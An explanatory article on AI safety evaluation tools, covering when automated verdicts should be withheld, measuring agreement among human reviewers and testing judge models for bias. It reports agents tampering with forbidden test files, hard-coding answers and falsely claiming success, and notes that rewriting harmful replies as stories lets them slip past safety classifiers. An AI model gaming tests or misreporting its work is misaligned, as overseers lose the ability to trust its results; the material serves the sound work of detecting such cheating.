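# When safety evaluation tools should withhold automated verdicts

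## What safety evaluation tools record and what a verdict adds

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI system does things it should not do, such as helping a fraudster, leaking a password or cheating on its task. Each run produces a transcript, also called a trace or log, which records all the messages, the model's written reasoning where the developer makes it visible, and any tool calls and their results. Most evaluation software then reduces the transcript to a verdict, a conclusion about the whole run such as "safe", "unsafe", "pass" or "fail".

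Many people who act on the verdicts never open a transcript. Anyone who builds or uses such a tool therefore needs to know when a verdict helps the person who must decide and when it misleads them. Where verdicts are likely to mislead, the tool can withhold them for some or all cases.

### Two kinds of test

In red-teaming, a tester plays the attacker by writing a hostile prompt, such as a request for a phishing email disguised as a scene from a novel, and reading the model's reply. The transcript can be very short. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes the simplest evaluation as a prompt, a response and grading logic. Other attacks run over many messages, and the transcript must then include all of them, along with any standing instructions the model received beforehand. Testers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts they scored as producing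 harmful output. Reading one reply takes about a minute, but deciding whether the phishing email would work on a real victim is harder.

An agent evaluation gives the model a task, a set of tools and an environment to use them in, often an isolated computer. The model chooses an action, the software carries it out and returns the result, and this repeats until the model submits its work or reaches a limit. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, divide the record of a run into inputs (the task instructions and tool settings), execution (every step of the loop, including error messages) and outputs (the final submission and its grading). They also want the log to include the grader's instructions and decision, because a brittle or erratic grader can give a misleading score even when the model's behaviour was clear.

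These records can be long. In *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) work through an example with 400 attempts at hacking challenges, each allowed up to 2.5 million tokens (word fragments). The records can also be incomplete. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) tested Claude models as coding agents, but Anthropic's programming interface left out their reasoning by default, so the record contains only their actions and what they wrote outside that reasoning.

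A transcript also doesn't establish what state things were in when the run ended. In an example from Anthropic's guide, an agent writes "Your flight has been booked", but someone has to check the airline's database to find out whether the booking exists.

### An agent that edits its tests

In an invented example, a coding agent has to repair a function that counts the days between two dates. The project comes with twelve tests, and the instructions forbid changing them. The agent rewrites the function and runs the tests, and one fails. It tries again and gets the same result. At step 14 it opens the test file and changes the expected answer in the failing test from 29 to 28, which is what its faulty function returns. The agent then reports that it has fixed the bug and that all twelve tests pass. A short program runs the tests, finds no failures and records a pass.

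Coding agents sometimes alter the tests they are supposed to pass. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) uses coding tasks whose tests contradict the written specification, so no honest solution can pass. In one transcript, Claude Sonnet 3.7 had been told in capitals not to modify the tests, but it reversed the assertion it could not satisfy and added a comment defending the change. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists this behaviour as "test-oracle tampering". It is a form of reward hacking, which means getting a passing score in a way the task's designers did not intend.

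How often agents cheat by modifying test files depends heavily on the set-up. *EvilGenie* (2025) found agents hard-coding the answers to test cases but no modified test files. In all 55 cheats that Ghosh collected from newer Claude models, the model likewise changed the solution and not the tests.

The pass in the date example is accurate in that the tests now in the folder succeed. But it is the wrong answer to whether the agent fixed the bug, and it has no bearing on whether the agent lied, which needs separate evidence. In a pilot with a small model, Ghosh found nine runs that a label based only on actions counted as false claims of success, although in each one the agent had edited the contradictory test and said so in its report. This disclosure matters little to the validity of a measurement. *AI models can cheat on evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, counts a run as cheating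 when it violates the evaluator's intent, whatever the model understood. The disclosure would matter a good deal to someone deciding whether to trust the agent with their own code.

### Who or what does the scoring

A scorer is whatever turns a transcript into a result, and it can be a code check, a judge model or a person.

The program that ran the twelve tests is a code check. Anthropic's guide says such checks are fast, cheap and reproducible, but break on valid answers that the people who wrote them did not foresee. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark about reproducing published research, partly because a grader rejected 96.12 when it expected 96.124991…. The model scored 95% after the grading and tasks were repaired and it was run in a less restrictive set-up. Code checks can also pass wrong answers when a model gets through in a way nobody anticipated. In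 the date example, running a clean copy of the tests would not be enough to prevent this, because a function that returns 29 for the one pair of dates in the failing test would pass that copy too. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports several agents that hard-coded plausible answers to get past unit tests.

A judge model is a language model prompted to assess another model's output or transcript. It can handle free text, which code checks handle badly. Dubois and colleagues first looked for refusals by searching for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry", but found that models refuse in too many different ways for this to work, so they switched to a judge model. Judge models are also useful when there are too many transcripts for people to read. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, had so many benchmarks and models to check for cheating that reading every transcript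 by hand was infeasible, according to NIST's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*.

Judge models fail in ways that code does not. A judge can give a different answer when it grades the same transcript again. Dubois and colleagues report that some judges start performing the task in the transcript instead of grading it, and some describe content that is not there. An agent's excuse can also mislead a judge. In one of Zhong and colleagues' cases, the agent wrote code to match a faulty test, and the judge accepted its justification of "backward compatibility".

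Evaluators still check automated verdicts against human labels, but human labelling is slow and expensive, and annotators disagree. In *International Joint Testing Exercise*, a project of AI safety institutes and government offices from several countries, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found cases where one annotator saw harm in a run and another did not. In the same exercise, one judge model differed from the human label on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and a second judge on 23% to 41%. The judges were usually more lenient than the humans. Because the annotators also disagreed with each other, some of the gap probably comes from the human labels.

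### Counting the errors

Measuring a scorer's accuracy requires runs whose true status is known for certain. Ghosh used 55 runs that passed an impossible version of a task, which can only be done by cheating, and 202 that passed the ordinary version. Ghosh then applied a set of fixed rules to search the records for signs of cheating, such as edited test files, attempts to reach the network, or test values copied into the solution.

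| | Rules raised an alarm | Rules raised no alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cheated (55 runs) | 27 | 28 |
| Agent was honest (202 runs) | 5 | 197 |

Sensitivity is the share of truly bad cases that the scorer marks as bad, 27 out of 55, or 49%. Specificity is the share of truly acceptable cases that it marks as acceptable, 197 out of 202, or 97.5%. The false-alarm rate is the share of acceptable cases that it marks as bad, 5 out of 202, or 2.5%. The base rate is the share of transcripts under review that contain the bad behaviour. In this table it is 55 out of 257, or 21%, and reflects how Ghosh put the set together. In each of the five false alarms, the scorer had flagged a real attempt to reach the network by an agent that had not cheated on the tests.

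A judge model reading the same runs caught all 55 cheats and also flagged five honest runs. That is an excellent result, but the cheats were all plain to see. Zhong and colleagues, using older judges, measured a sensitivity of 86% to 89% on simple programming puzzles and only 42% to 65% on larger projects with many files. A sensitivity figure is therefore close to meaningless unless it is reported with the kind of material the judge was tested on.

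The base rate matters just as much to someone looking at a single alarm. Write *s* for sensitivity, *f* for the false-alarm rate and *b* for the base rate. The share of alarms that are correct is then

*sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

In the table, 27 of the 32 alarms are right, or 84%. Suppose the same rules were applied to 1,000 runs in which 2.8% cheat, the rate Ghosh measured for Claude Opus 5.5 on impossible tasks. They would catch about 14 of the 28 cheats and flag about 24 of the 972 honest runs. Only about 14 of the 38 alarms would be right, so a reviewer who treated "cheated" as a finding would be wrong more often than not. Unflagged runs would be more trustworthy, since about 1.5% of them would hide a cheat, compared with 12% in the table.

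Evaluators seldom know the base rate in advance. When the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its own cybersecurity tests, it found a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* treats such figures as lower bounds because the judge model that produces them may miss cases.

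### What the reviewer can see

Instead of a verdict, a tool can output a graded score, a flag that points to a passage, or an ordered record with no conclusion. Many tools combine these.

A verdict alone discards the most information. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) includes a prompt that requires a judge to label each edit an agent makes to its code or tests as HACK or NOT. The judge must also cite the specific lines in one sentence, which at least gives a reader somewhere to start, but it cannot answer that the evidence is insufficient.

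The meaning of a graded score depends on what the scale measures. A 7 out of 10 could be a rating of how harmful a reply is or how confident the judge is, and readers who see only the 7 may confuse the two. NIST's judges give a confidence from 1 to 10 for each type of cheating they detect. The published results then count a detection wherever the average across judges reaches 5. This threshold turns the score back into a verdict, so the totals don't distinguish a run that averaged 5 from one that averaged 9.5.

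A flag marks a transcript or passage for review without stating what it shows. For the date example, it might read "step 14: agent writes to the test file". A reviewer can check this in seconds, and a mistaken flag does little harm. NIST's system prompts its judges for the relevant message numbers, and Dubois and colleagues recommend making judges cite passages because judges sometimes report things that never happened. The danger with flags is that a reviewer may assume unflagged passages contain no problems.

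An ordered record would list the events: the agent rewrites the function, one test fails, the agent rewrites the function again, one test fails, the agent edits the test file, all tests pass, and the agent reports success. Inspect, AISI's evaluation software, has one tool for reading log files and a separate one for scanning them for problems. Even a plain list requires choices about what to include. An entry that read "agent edits two files" would omit the fact that matters here, which is that one of them was the test file.

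### Ways of withholding a verdict

The judge itself can be allowed to answer "cannot tell". Anthropic advises giving a judge model an "Unknown" option for cases where it lacks the information, so that it does not make something up. If the log in the date example were missing the instruction not to touch the tests, a judge could see the edit at step 14 but could not establish that it broke a rule, so "cannot tell" would be the correct answer. In the international exercise, human annotators could mark a run "NA" when none of the pass or fail descriptions applied. The judge models had no such option, so they had to pass or fail even the runs that annotators had marked "NA". Seah and colleagues left those runs out when they calculated disagreement, so the published rates do not show how the judges performed on them.

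Alternatively, the tool sends the case to a person. The judge may have given a definite answer, but one that fails a separate rule for when its answers can be used alone. Dubois and colleagues suggest running several detection methods side by side and reading the cases on which they disagree. The date example would qualify if the judge model objected to the run that the code check passed. The tool's coverage is the share of cases on which it still gives a verdict, so if it hands over 40 of 400 runs, its coverage is 90%.

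A tool can also produce a verdict but hide it until the reviewer has recorded their own. After feedback on an earlier round, the organisers of the international exercise kept the judges' assessments apart from the main annotation sheet to avoid influencing the annotators. This is meant to reduce automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's suggestion and search less for contrary evidence. A reviewer who sees "pass" before opening the transcript may stop reading before step 14. Hiding the verdict doesn't save the reviewer any reading, but it keeps the two opinions separate.

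Finally, the tool may never produce a verdict. It supplies the ordered record, perhaps with flags, and the reviewer draws the conclusion. This takes little effort for a run of sixteen steps, but with 400 runs of up to 2.5 million tokens each, most of the transcripts will go unread.

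## Measuring how far human reviewers agree

Evaluators usually check a judge model by comparing its labels with labels that people gave to the same cases. This only works if the people agree with each other. Suppose two reviewers read 100 transcripts and disagree about 25 of them. A judge that matches one reviewer perfectly will still differ from the other on 25 transcripts, and changing the judge can reduce that number only by making it disagree with the first reviewer. Evaluators therefore need to measure how often reviewers agree before using their labels to check a judge.

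How far human reviewers agree depends heavily on the question. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) classifies models' replies to users who disagree with them. Two experts independently labelled the same 100 replies. They agreed almost perfectly on whether the model had explicitly apologised, with a kappa of 0.91. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. On a finer distinction about the outcome of the disputed claim, the experts' kappa was 0.54. The judge model's kappa with a human on that label was 0.52, so two experts with the same instructions did hardly better. Without that comparison, someone might have spent weeks rewriting the judge's prompt to raise its score.

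*EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which checks model responses for violations of a rubric, also used agreement between humans as the benchmark for its automated judge. Six annotators split 90 responses, with two people reading each one. Kappa was 0.76 between humans and 0.71 between the judge and the humans, so making the judge imitate individual annotators more closely would improve it little.

Reviewers can agree and still be wrong. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation teams. They warn that annotators can agree because they all misread the concept in the same way. In the date example, two reviewers who read only the agent's final report would agree that it had fixed the bug. High agreement alone therefore doesn't make the labels trustworthy, though low agreement is still a reason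 to stop and find out why.

### Labelling the same cases twice

Measuring agreement starts with a written criterion. In the date example, "Did the agent cheat?" is too loose, because one reviewer may be thinking of the edited test and another of the misleading report. Two narrower questions would work better: did the agent change a file it had been told not to change, and did it admit this in its report?

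The criterion also has to specify the unit that reviewers label. One of Harvey and colleagues' interviewees had coded trial transcripts for gender stereotypes, and the team chose longer passages because people agreed on them more easily. As a result, a remark made three times in one exchange counted once. The same choice arises with agent transcripts. Reviewers will probably agree more easily on whether a run contains a forbidden action than on which steps do, but a label for the whole run doesn't distinguish an agent that tried once from one that tried nine times.

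At least two people then label the same sample without seeing each other's answers. They should not see the judge's label either or, where possible, know which model's output they are reading. In *SARSteer*, which presents a defence that makes audio models refuse harmful spoken requests, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) hid all of this from their annotators, as well as whether the defence was switched on.

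The evaluator calculates agreement before the reviewers discuss the cases. The reviewers then go through their disagreements, work out what caused each one and revise the criterion. Next, they label new cases. If they relabeled the old ones, they would partly be remembering the answers they had just settled on, so agreement would rise even if the new wording were no clearer.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTABSTAIN*, went through this cycle three times before their formal check, sampling 100 pairs of tasks in each round. Their benchmark tests whether agents know when not to act, for instance when a user wants a flight cancelled and rebooked but no replacement is available. In the early rounds, they found that the rubric did not cover an agent that refuses the dangerous step but completes the harmless ones, and they decided to count this as abstaining.

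For *AbstentionBench* (2025), a related benchmark on unanswerable questions, three authors independently labelled 300 responses and discussed every case on which they disagreed. They used half of the labels to improve the benchmark's automated judge and kept the other half for the final test, so that they did not test the judge on cases they had used to tune it.

### Kappa and alpha

Raw agreement, the share of cases on which two raters give the same label, is hard to interpret because some of it would happen anyway. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *P* is the observed agreement and *E* is the agreement expected by chance, then

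κ = (*P* − *E*) / (1 − *E*).

To find *E* for a yes-or-no label, suppose that one rater flags a share *a* of the cases, the other flags a share *b*, and each hands out flags at random. They would both flag a share *ab* and both leave alone a share (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*), so

*E* = *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*).

In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with images and tools, three people labelled the same 100 runs and passed just under half of them. Pairs of reviewers agreed on 89% of runs on average. Because passes and failures were almost evenly split, they would have agreed on about 51% by chance, and kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0.78.

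Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters who have both labelled every case. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024), a paper about judge models, also uses Fleiss's kappa, which extends the idea to three or more raters. Krippendorff's alpha is needed for less tidy data. It is defined as 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ, where *D*ₒ is the observed disagreement and *D*ₑ the disagreement expected by chance. It allows for missing labels, so it suits a team of ten splitting 400 transcripts, with two readers for some and three for others. It can also account for distance on a scale. If reviewers rate severity from 1 to 10, alpha can treat a 7 against an 8 as a small disagreement and a 2 against a 9 as a large one, whereas ordinary kappa counts both as mismatches. For two raters with a complete set of yes-or-no labels, alpha and kappa are nearly always close, so there is no need to switch.

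There is no accepted threshold for a good agreement score. *EUDAIMONIA* follows a common convention in calling 0.71 "substantial", but Harvey and colleagues report that it is unclear which statistic or cut-off to use, and that their interviewees often aimed for high agreement because outsiders expected it. The counts behind the statistic are more useful than a label like "substantial", as the next two tables illustrate.

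### When failures are rare

Two reviewers read the same 1,000 transcripts, looking for a failure that seldom happens. These are invented numbers.

| | Reviewer B flags | Reviewer B does not flag |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A flags | 5 | 15 |
| Reviewer A does not flag | 15 | 965 |

Reviewers A and B agree on 970 of 1,000 transcripts, a raw agreement of 97%. But each flags only 2% of transcripts, and two people flagging at random at that rate would agree on 0.02 × 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.98 = 96.08% of them. Kappa is therefore (0.9700 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608), or about 0.23. Almost all of the agreement is on transcripts that neither reviewer flagged. B flags only one in four of the transcripts that A flags.

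The table would look the same if there were 20 real failures and each reviewer caught ten of them, five of which were the same, and also flagged ten harmless transcripts. Each reviewer would then have missed half of the failures, including five that neither caught, but a report could still truthfully give their agreement as 97%.

If the same two people reviewed 200 transcripts, half of them real failures, and made errors at the same rates as before, raw agreement would fall to 74% and kappa would rise to about 0.32. So neither figure can be compared across samples with different base rates. A sample with more failures is still useful, because five joint flags are very little evidence. Even after two people have read 1,000 transcripts each, the 95% confidence interval for the kappa of 0.23 runs from roughly 0.05 to 0.4. An evaluator can enrich the sample with transcripts that a keyword search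 or another independent signal has picked out.

Some researchers respond to a low kappa by reporting a different statistic. Liu and colleagues had three annotators judge whether 100 of the benchmark's task pairs were well designed. The annotators accepted 96, 94 and 98 of them and all agreed on 89, yet Fleiss's kappa was 0.045. Liu and colleagues instead reported Gwet's AC1, which was 0.921, arguing that kappa understates reliability when one label is very common. AC1 assumes far less agreement by chance in such cases. For the table of 1,000 transcripts, it would be 0.97.

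The low kappa was informative here, despite the standard objection to the measure. The three annotators made 12 rejections across 11 task pairs, so they never all rejected the same pair. Three outside annotators later checked 40 more pairs and accepted a similar share, between 92.5% and 95%. They were unanimous on 39, including two that all three rejected, and kappa was 0.866. The numbers are small, but kappa can evidently be high when failures are rare, provided that reviewers find the same failures. AC1 was above 0.9 in both rounds, so it would have given little sign of the difference.

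Raw agreement can also mislead when a judge is compared with a human and failures are rare. *MM-ToolSandBox* used a second judge to look for failures on the user's side of the conversation, which a human annotator had found in only 10 of 100 runs. The judge agreed with the annotator on 77% of runs, with a kappa of 0.142. Passing every run would have produced 90% agreement.

A report on rare failures should therefore print all four counts. If there's room for only one number, the overlap among flags is better than raw agreement. In the invented example, the two reviewers raised 40 flags, and 10 of them (25%) were on transcripts that both had flagged.

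### When the errors run one way

Kappa can also be high even when the labels are badly skewed. Lin and colleagues compared their judge with human labels on 500 responses from five audio models, with and without their defence and under two kinds of attack.

| | Judge: safe | Judge: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Humans: safe | 271 | 43 |
| Humans: unsafe | 3 | 183 |

The humans and the judge agreed on 454 of 500 responses (90.8%). The humans called 314 responses safe and the judge 274, which gives an expected agreement of 51.2% and a kappa of 0.81, a strong result by the usual conventions. However, 43 of the judge's 226 "unsafe" labels are wrong (19%), compared with 3 of its 274 "safe" labels (about 1%). The judge labeled 45.2% of responses unsafe, compared with 37.2% for the humans.

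If the 46 errors had been split evenly, 23 each way, kappa would have been 0.80 and the judge's overall rate would have been exactly right. Kappa is nearly the same for the even split and the actual one, but the difference between them matters a great deal to anyone who wants to quote the rate or act on a single "unsafe" label.

In all 43 false alarms, the audio model refused and then offered related but harmless material, such as advice on prevention. An error this regular is much easier to deal with than random noise. Lin and colleagues conclude that their published attack success rates are upper bounds and that their defence works better than the figures suggest. The claim about upper bounds is nearly right, apart from the three misses. The claim about the defence holds only if the judge made more false alarms with the defence on than with it off. That is plausible, since the defence produces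 more refusals, but the table pools all the conditions and so cannot show it.

The paper also doesn't report how often its annotators agreed with one another, so a reader can't tell how many of the 43 cases were easy for a person to judge.

### How well reviewers have agreed in practice

Liu and colleagues report high agreement among human annotators. In their formal check, three annotators each judged whether the agent had abstained in each of 200 responses. They were unanimous on 91.5% of responses, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.865. About 32% of the labels were "abstained", so the rare-failure problem did not arise.

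The judge differed from the human majority on 4 of the 200 responses, each of which it labelled an abstention when most annotators did not. The annotators split two to one on 17 responses, so each was outvoted on about six on average. The judge therefore agreed with the majority at least as often as a typical annotator did, even though each annotator's own vote counted toward that majority.

The three annotators in that check had also helped write the paper, so they might be expected to agree on how to apply its rubric. Three outsiders therefore labeled 80 new responses. Kappa was slightly higher, at 0.913, and the judge differed from the majority on two responses. These results are about as good as such checks produce, but the question was narrow, because the judge read only the agent's closing message while a separate program checked the tool calls.

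Agreement varied much more from measure to measure in a study of telephone agents for shops and telecoms companies. In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation*, Singh, Purwar and Srivastava (2026) had three annotators score 242 conversations on twelve measures. The conversations fell into six groups, covering two industries and three agent setups. For each group, they divided the gap between the highest and lowest annotator's averages by the mean of all three. Averaged over the groups, this spread was 0.11 for whether the agent got key details right, 0.27 for whether its requests for confirmation were necessary, 0.46 for the number of turns it took to recover from an error, and 0.77 for whether it reached the customer's goal after a speech-recognition error. In one group of telecoms calls, the annotators' average counts of recovery turns were 1.3, 2.0 and 4.9.

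The measures on which people disagreed most with each other were different from those on which the judges disagreed most with people. For the safety of irreversible actions in the telecoms calls, all three annotators gave average scores between 0.79 and 1.00, while the two judge models gave scores around 0.2. Because the annotators were fairly consistent, it makes sense to look for the fault in the judges or their instructions. For recovery turns, it makes more sense to begin with the counting rule, since there is no stable human figure for a judge to match.

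The study's evidence on human agreement is weaker than it looks. It compares averages rather than individual conversations, so two annotators could disagree about every call and still get the same score. One annotator's scores for the retail calls are identical across all three set-ups on every measure, so they provide no independent check there. A few of the recall scores are above 1, which is impossible under the usual definition of recall.

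The hardest case is a task with no right answer to look up. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to rate 135 research proposals written by a model. Four researchers independently scored each proposal from 1 to 5 and reported how confident they were. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. *TASTE* measured agreement by comparing which of two proposals a researcher preferred with the preferences of the two researchers in the other pair, who had not taken part in that researcher's discussion.

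Before discussion, agreement was 53%, compared with about 50% expected by chance. After discussion, the preferences that researchers held with strong confidence matched the other pair's 68% of the time. The improvement needed both discussion and strong confidence. Agreement after discussion was only 49% across all confidence levels, and strong confidence without discussion gave 59%. Averaging the partners' original scores gave only 57%, so discussion seems to have added something that averaging could not. But the strong-confidence group had only 58 preferences, and 30 of them came from one researcher.

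The final benchmark consists of 92 comparisons in which a researcher was strongly confident after discussion and the scores differed by at least two points. Baig and colleagues estimate human agreement on these at 77%. Often no single researcher outside the original pair had scored both proposals, so they drew a score for each proposal at random from the other pair's ratings and compared the two scores. A more usual measure, which uses only cases where another researcher had rated both proposals, gives 83% but covers only 50 of the 92 comparisons. Both figures describe comparisons selected for being clear. On a scale like kappa's, where chance agreement (here 50%) is 0 and perfect agreement is 1, 77% corresponds to about 0.54 and the original 53% to about 0.06.

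The best model tested scored 60%. Experienced researchers don't reach 100% either, so treating 100% as the target would overstate the model's shortfall.

### Why reviewers disagree

The TASTE discussions also provide a rare breakdown of why researchers disagreed. In 17% of 129 recorded disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal. Another 11% came from confusing text or an unclear question, and 9% from someone not knowing about earlier work. In 21%, the researchers weighed importance, feasibility and novelty differently. These shares are approximate because an Anthropic model summarised and sorted the conversations.

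Misreading, a form of carelessness, is the one cause of disagreement that more labelling can fix. If three reviewers each misread 10% of cases at random, their majority verdict will be wrong on only 2.8%. This holds only if their errors are independent. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, studied 350 conversations that 123 people had each labelled for safety. They fitted a small set of rules to each person's labels and compared these with rules fitted to experts' labels. Some annotators had marked conversations as unsafe because the user had said something harmful, although their task was to judge the model's reply. If enough people make that mistake, a larger panel will repeat it, so they need clearer training.

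A vague criterion needs rewriting. Other annotators in the same data marked replies as unsafe when the model changed the subject instead of refusing, and the policy did not specify whether that was acceptable. More labels would measure the disagreement over the wording more precisely but would not resolve it. Harvey and colleagues cite research on managers who took low agreement as a sign of bad work and refused to pay large numbers of annotators, when the problem was more likely to be the instructions or the data.

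Missing context has a different remedy. If the log lacks an instruction that reviewers need, even ten reviewers can only guess. Someone has to recover the instruction, or the reviewers need a "cannot tell" option, as judge models do. Sometimes reviewers lack background knowledge, such as the earlier research in the TASTE discussions, which a short briefing may supply.

Differences of value persist even when everyone has read carefully and has the same information. Oesterling and colleagues describe a conversation in which the user insisted that the Earth is flat and the model answered kindly, then moved on to Mount Everest. Millennial annotators tended to call the reply unsafe, while older ones were more likely to accept it. Oesterling and colleagues do not claim that age causes the difference. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) finds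 that culture matters even in general safety datasets not designed to bring out cultural disagreement.

These four causes leave out the largest category in TASTE, at 23%, which was differing expectations about facts, such as whether a technique would carry over to new settings. Safety reviewers face the same difficulty when they guess whether a phishing email would fool anyone. Asking more reviewers won't settle that question, but testing the email might.

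An evaluator can help identify why reviewers disagree by having them label some cases again a few weeks later. Careless slips tend to change on a second reading, while differences of value mostly remain. Papers rarely report this check. Harvey and colleagues cite a count of 56 that do, out of more than 80,000 in an archive of computational linguistics. Relabeling can't distinguish disagreement over values from disagreement caused by a vague criterion that each reviewer reads consistently in their own way, so reviewers should write down how they understood the rule and which passage decided their label.

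Even then, vagueness and values are hard to separate, as Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge. Adding "changing the subject counts as safe" to the policy clarifies the wording, but also settles the dispute in favour of one side. Kappa will probably rise afterwards, which would show that the reviewers can follow the rule, though some may still think it wrong.

### Reporting the split

Majority voting makes sense when there is a right answer that individual reviewers sometimes miss. When reviewers disagree about what counts as harm, the vote only shows which view was more common on that panel. Oesterling and colleagues found that most of the demographic groups they examined had consistent rules for judging certain replies unsafe, even though the overall majority called those replies safe. A single "safe" label hides this disagreement. A label such as "Safe, by 70 votes to 53, with the split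 mainly over whether changing the subject is enough" takes one more line and shows readers what the dispute is about.

A small panel can show that people's values differ, but measuring how many people hold each view requires a larger one. If the wider population were evenly divided over a reply, three randomly chosen reviewers would still be unanimous a quarter of the time.

The obvious reply is that somebody still has to decide whether to release a model or whether a filter should block a message. Several people interviewed by Harvey and colleagues believed that some of their cases were truly ambiguous but needed a single label for the next stage of their work.

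Decisions need a threshold, but it doesn't have to be built into the labels. If the tool records how reviewers voted, a developer could block a reply about self-harm if a fifth of them object, and allow a rude joke unless most of them do. The developer couldn't apply the first rule if the tool stored only the majority label. Software that has to act without human supervision does need a fixed threshold. The people responsible should choose it before they see the results, publish it, and keep the vote counts, so that others can work out what a different threshold would have changed.

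## Testing a judge model on red-teaming outputs

Once reviewers agree well enough on their labels, an evaluator can use those labels to test a judge model. A single accuracy figure is of little use because red-teaming outputs come from many models under many attacks. But many of a judge's errors follow patterns, so an evaluator can trigger them deliberately and count them.

### How a judge model reaches a label

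The evaluation software builds a prompt containing instructions, a rubric that defines what counts as harmful, the user's request and the model's reply. The judge generates text in the requested format, often a short explanation and a label, and the software extracts the label. For the phishing email disguised as a scene from a novel, the rubric might define a reply as harmful if someone could send the email to a real victim with few changes. General models such as GPT-4o can take any rubric. Developers train specialised judges, such as Meta's Llama Guard, to classify harmful content, and these judges usually return only a label.

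Judge models sometimes return no label. Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, tested 37 general models as judges and found that some, Llama 3.3 70B in particular, occasionally refused to assess harmful material. They had to drop OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini because content filters blocked the inputs. A tool should record such cases as missing, because if it treats every reply without a "harmful" label as safe, the worst outputs are the most likely to be wrongly marked safe.

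*Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) splits the judgment into two steps. The judge first works out what a text is about and how severe it is, then applies the policy to that reading. A judge that doesn't know a new slang word fails at the first step, and a glossary can help. On 194 English prompts that used slang or referred to events from after July 2024, a short explanation of the unfamiliar term raised the judges' average F1 score by 0.06. (F1 combines sensitivity with the share of alarms that are correct, and 1 is perfect.) A glossary doesn't help when a judge understands the text but applies its own rule instead of the policy.

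### A consistent judge can still be wrong

The easiest test is to run the judge again on the same output and see whether the label changes, but a judge can pass by repeating the same mistake on every run. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) reports about 541,000 judgments from 21 judge models on general benchmarks of answer quality, where the judge picks the better of two answers. One small model, Qwen 3 8B, had the highest test-retest reliability in the study, at 0.992, but it also favored one position. Each pair was shown in both orders, so a judge with no order bias would pick the first position exactly half the time. Qwen 3 8B chose one of the two positions 69% of the time.

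Repetition exposes only random error, so running Qwen 3 8B five times and taking the majority label would not reduce its order bias. Order bias also varies widely between related models. The deviation from 50% was 12.5 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.2 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Red-teaming judges mostly assess one reply at a time, so order matters less for them. It can affect the verdict when a tool asks which of two defences produced the safer reply, and possibly when a rubric lists its labels in a fixed order. An evaluator can test for this by swapping the order and counting the verdicts that change. The test cases should be realistic, because their difficulty affects the result. Across 16 of the judges, the median share of verdicts that changed after a swap was 9% on one benchmark and 17% on a harder one.

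### Length, style and related models

To test for length bias, an evaluator writes a longer and a shorter version of each reply with the same content and checks whether the judge gives both the same label, as it should. Recent studies disagree about how large this bias is. Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges and found almost none. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for every judge. Soumik, in *Judging the Judges*, tested five judges and found that the Llama and Gemini models clearly preferred longer answers, with scores between 0.24 and 0.44. Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards concise answers (−0.12), and GPT-4o was close to neutral.

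Norman and colleagues used ordinary pairs from an existing benchmark, whose answers differ in many ways besides length. Soumik isolated length better by using pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other. Neither study tested whether padding makes a judge more likely to pass a harmful reply, so a red-team evaluator has to check that separately.

Style had a larger effect than order in Soumik's tests. Style bias ranged from 0.10 to 0.76 depending on the judge, while order bias never exceeded 0.04. The style bias mostly favoured text with headings and bullet points over plain prose.

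Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had already found, in *Know Thy Judge*, that the style of a reply can affect a safety judge's verdict. They took 100 replies, half of them harmful, and had a language model rewrite each one as a bullet-point list, a news report and a story. A human annotator who hadn't seen the original labels gave the rewritten replies the same labels at least 99% of the time, so the rewriting had barely changed which replies were harmful. The table gives the share of harmful replies that each judge marked as safe.

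| Judge | Original replies | Rewritten as stories |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% |

The HarmBench classifier, a specialised judge that comes with a widely used red-teaming benchmark, missed 6 of the 50 harmful replies before they were rewritten as stories and 18 afterwards. This is the 0.24 rise in the false-negative rate (the share of harmful replies marked safe) for which the paper is known. The classifier also raised fewer false alarms on the stories, so its overall accuracy fell only from 83% to 75% even though its misses tripled. Llama Guard 3 had slightly fewer misses and more false alarms on the stories. Rewriting the replies as bullet points made all four judges slightly more accurate.

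These numbers are small and the judges are old, but sensitivity to style can seriously distort comparisons between models. If one model tends to answer in narrative and another in lists, a style-sensitive judge can rate the first as safer even when both are equally likely to help an attacker.

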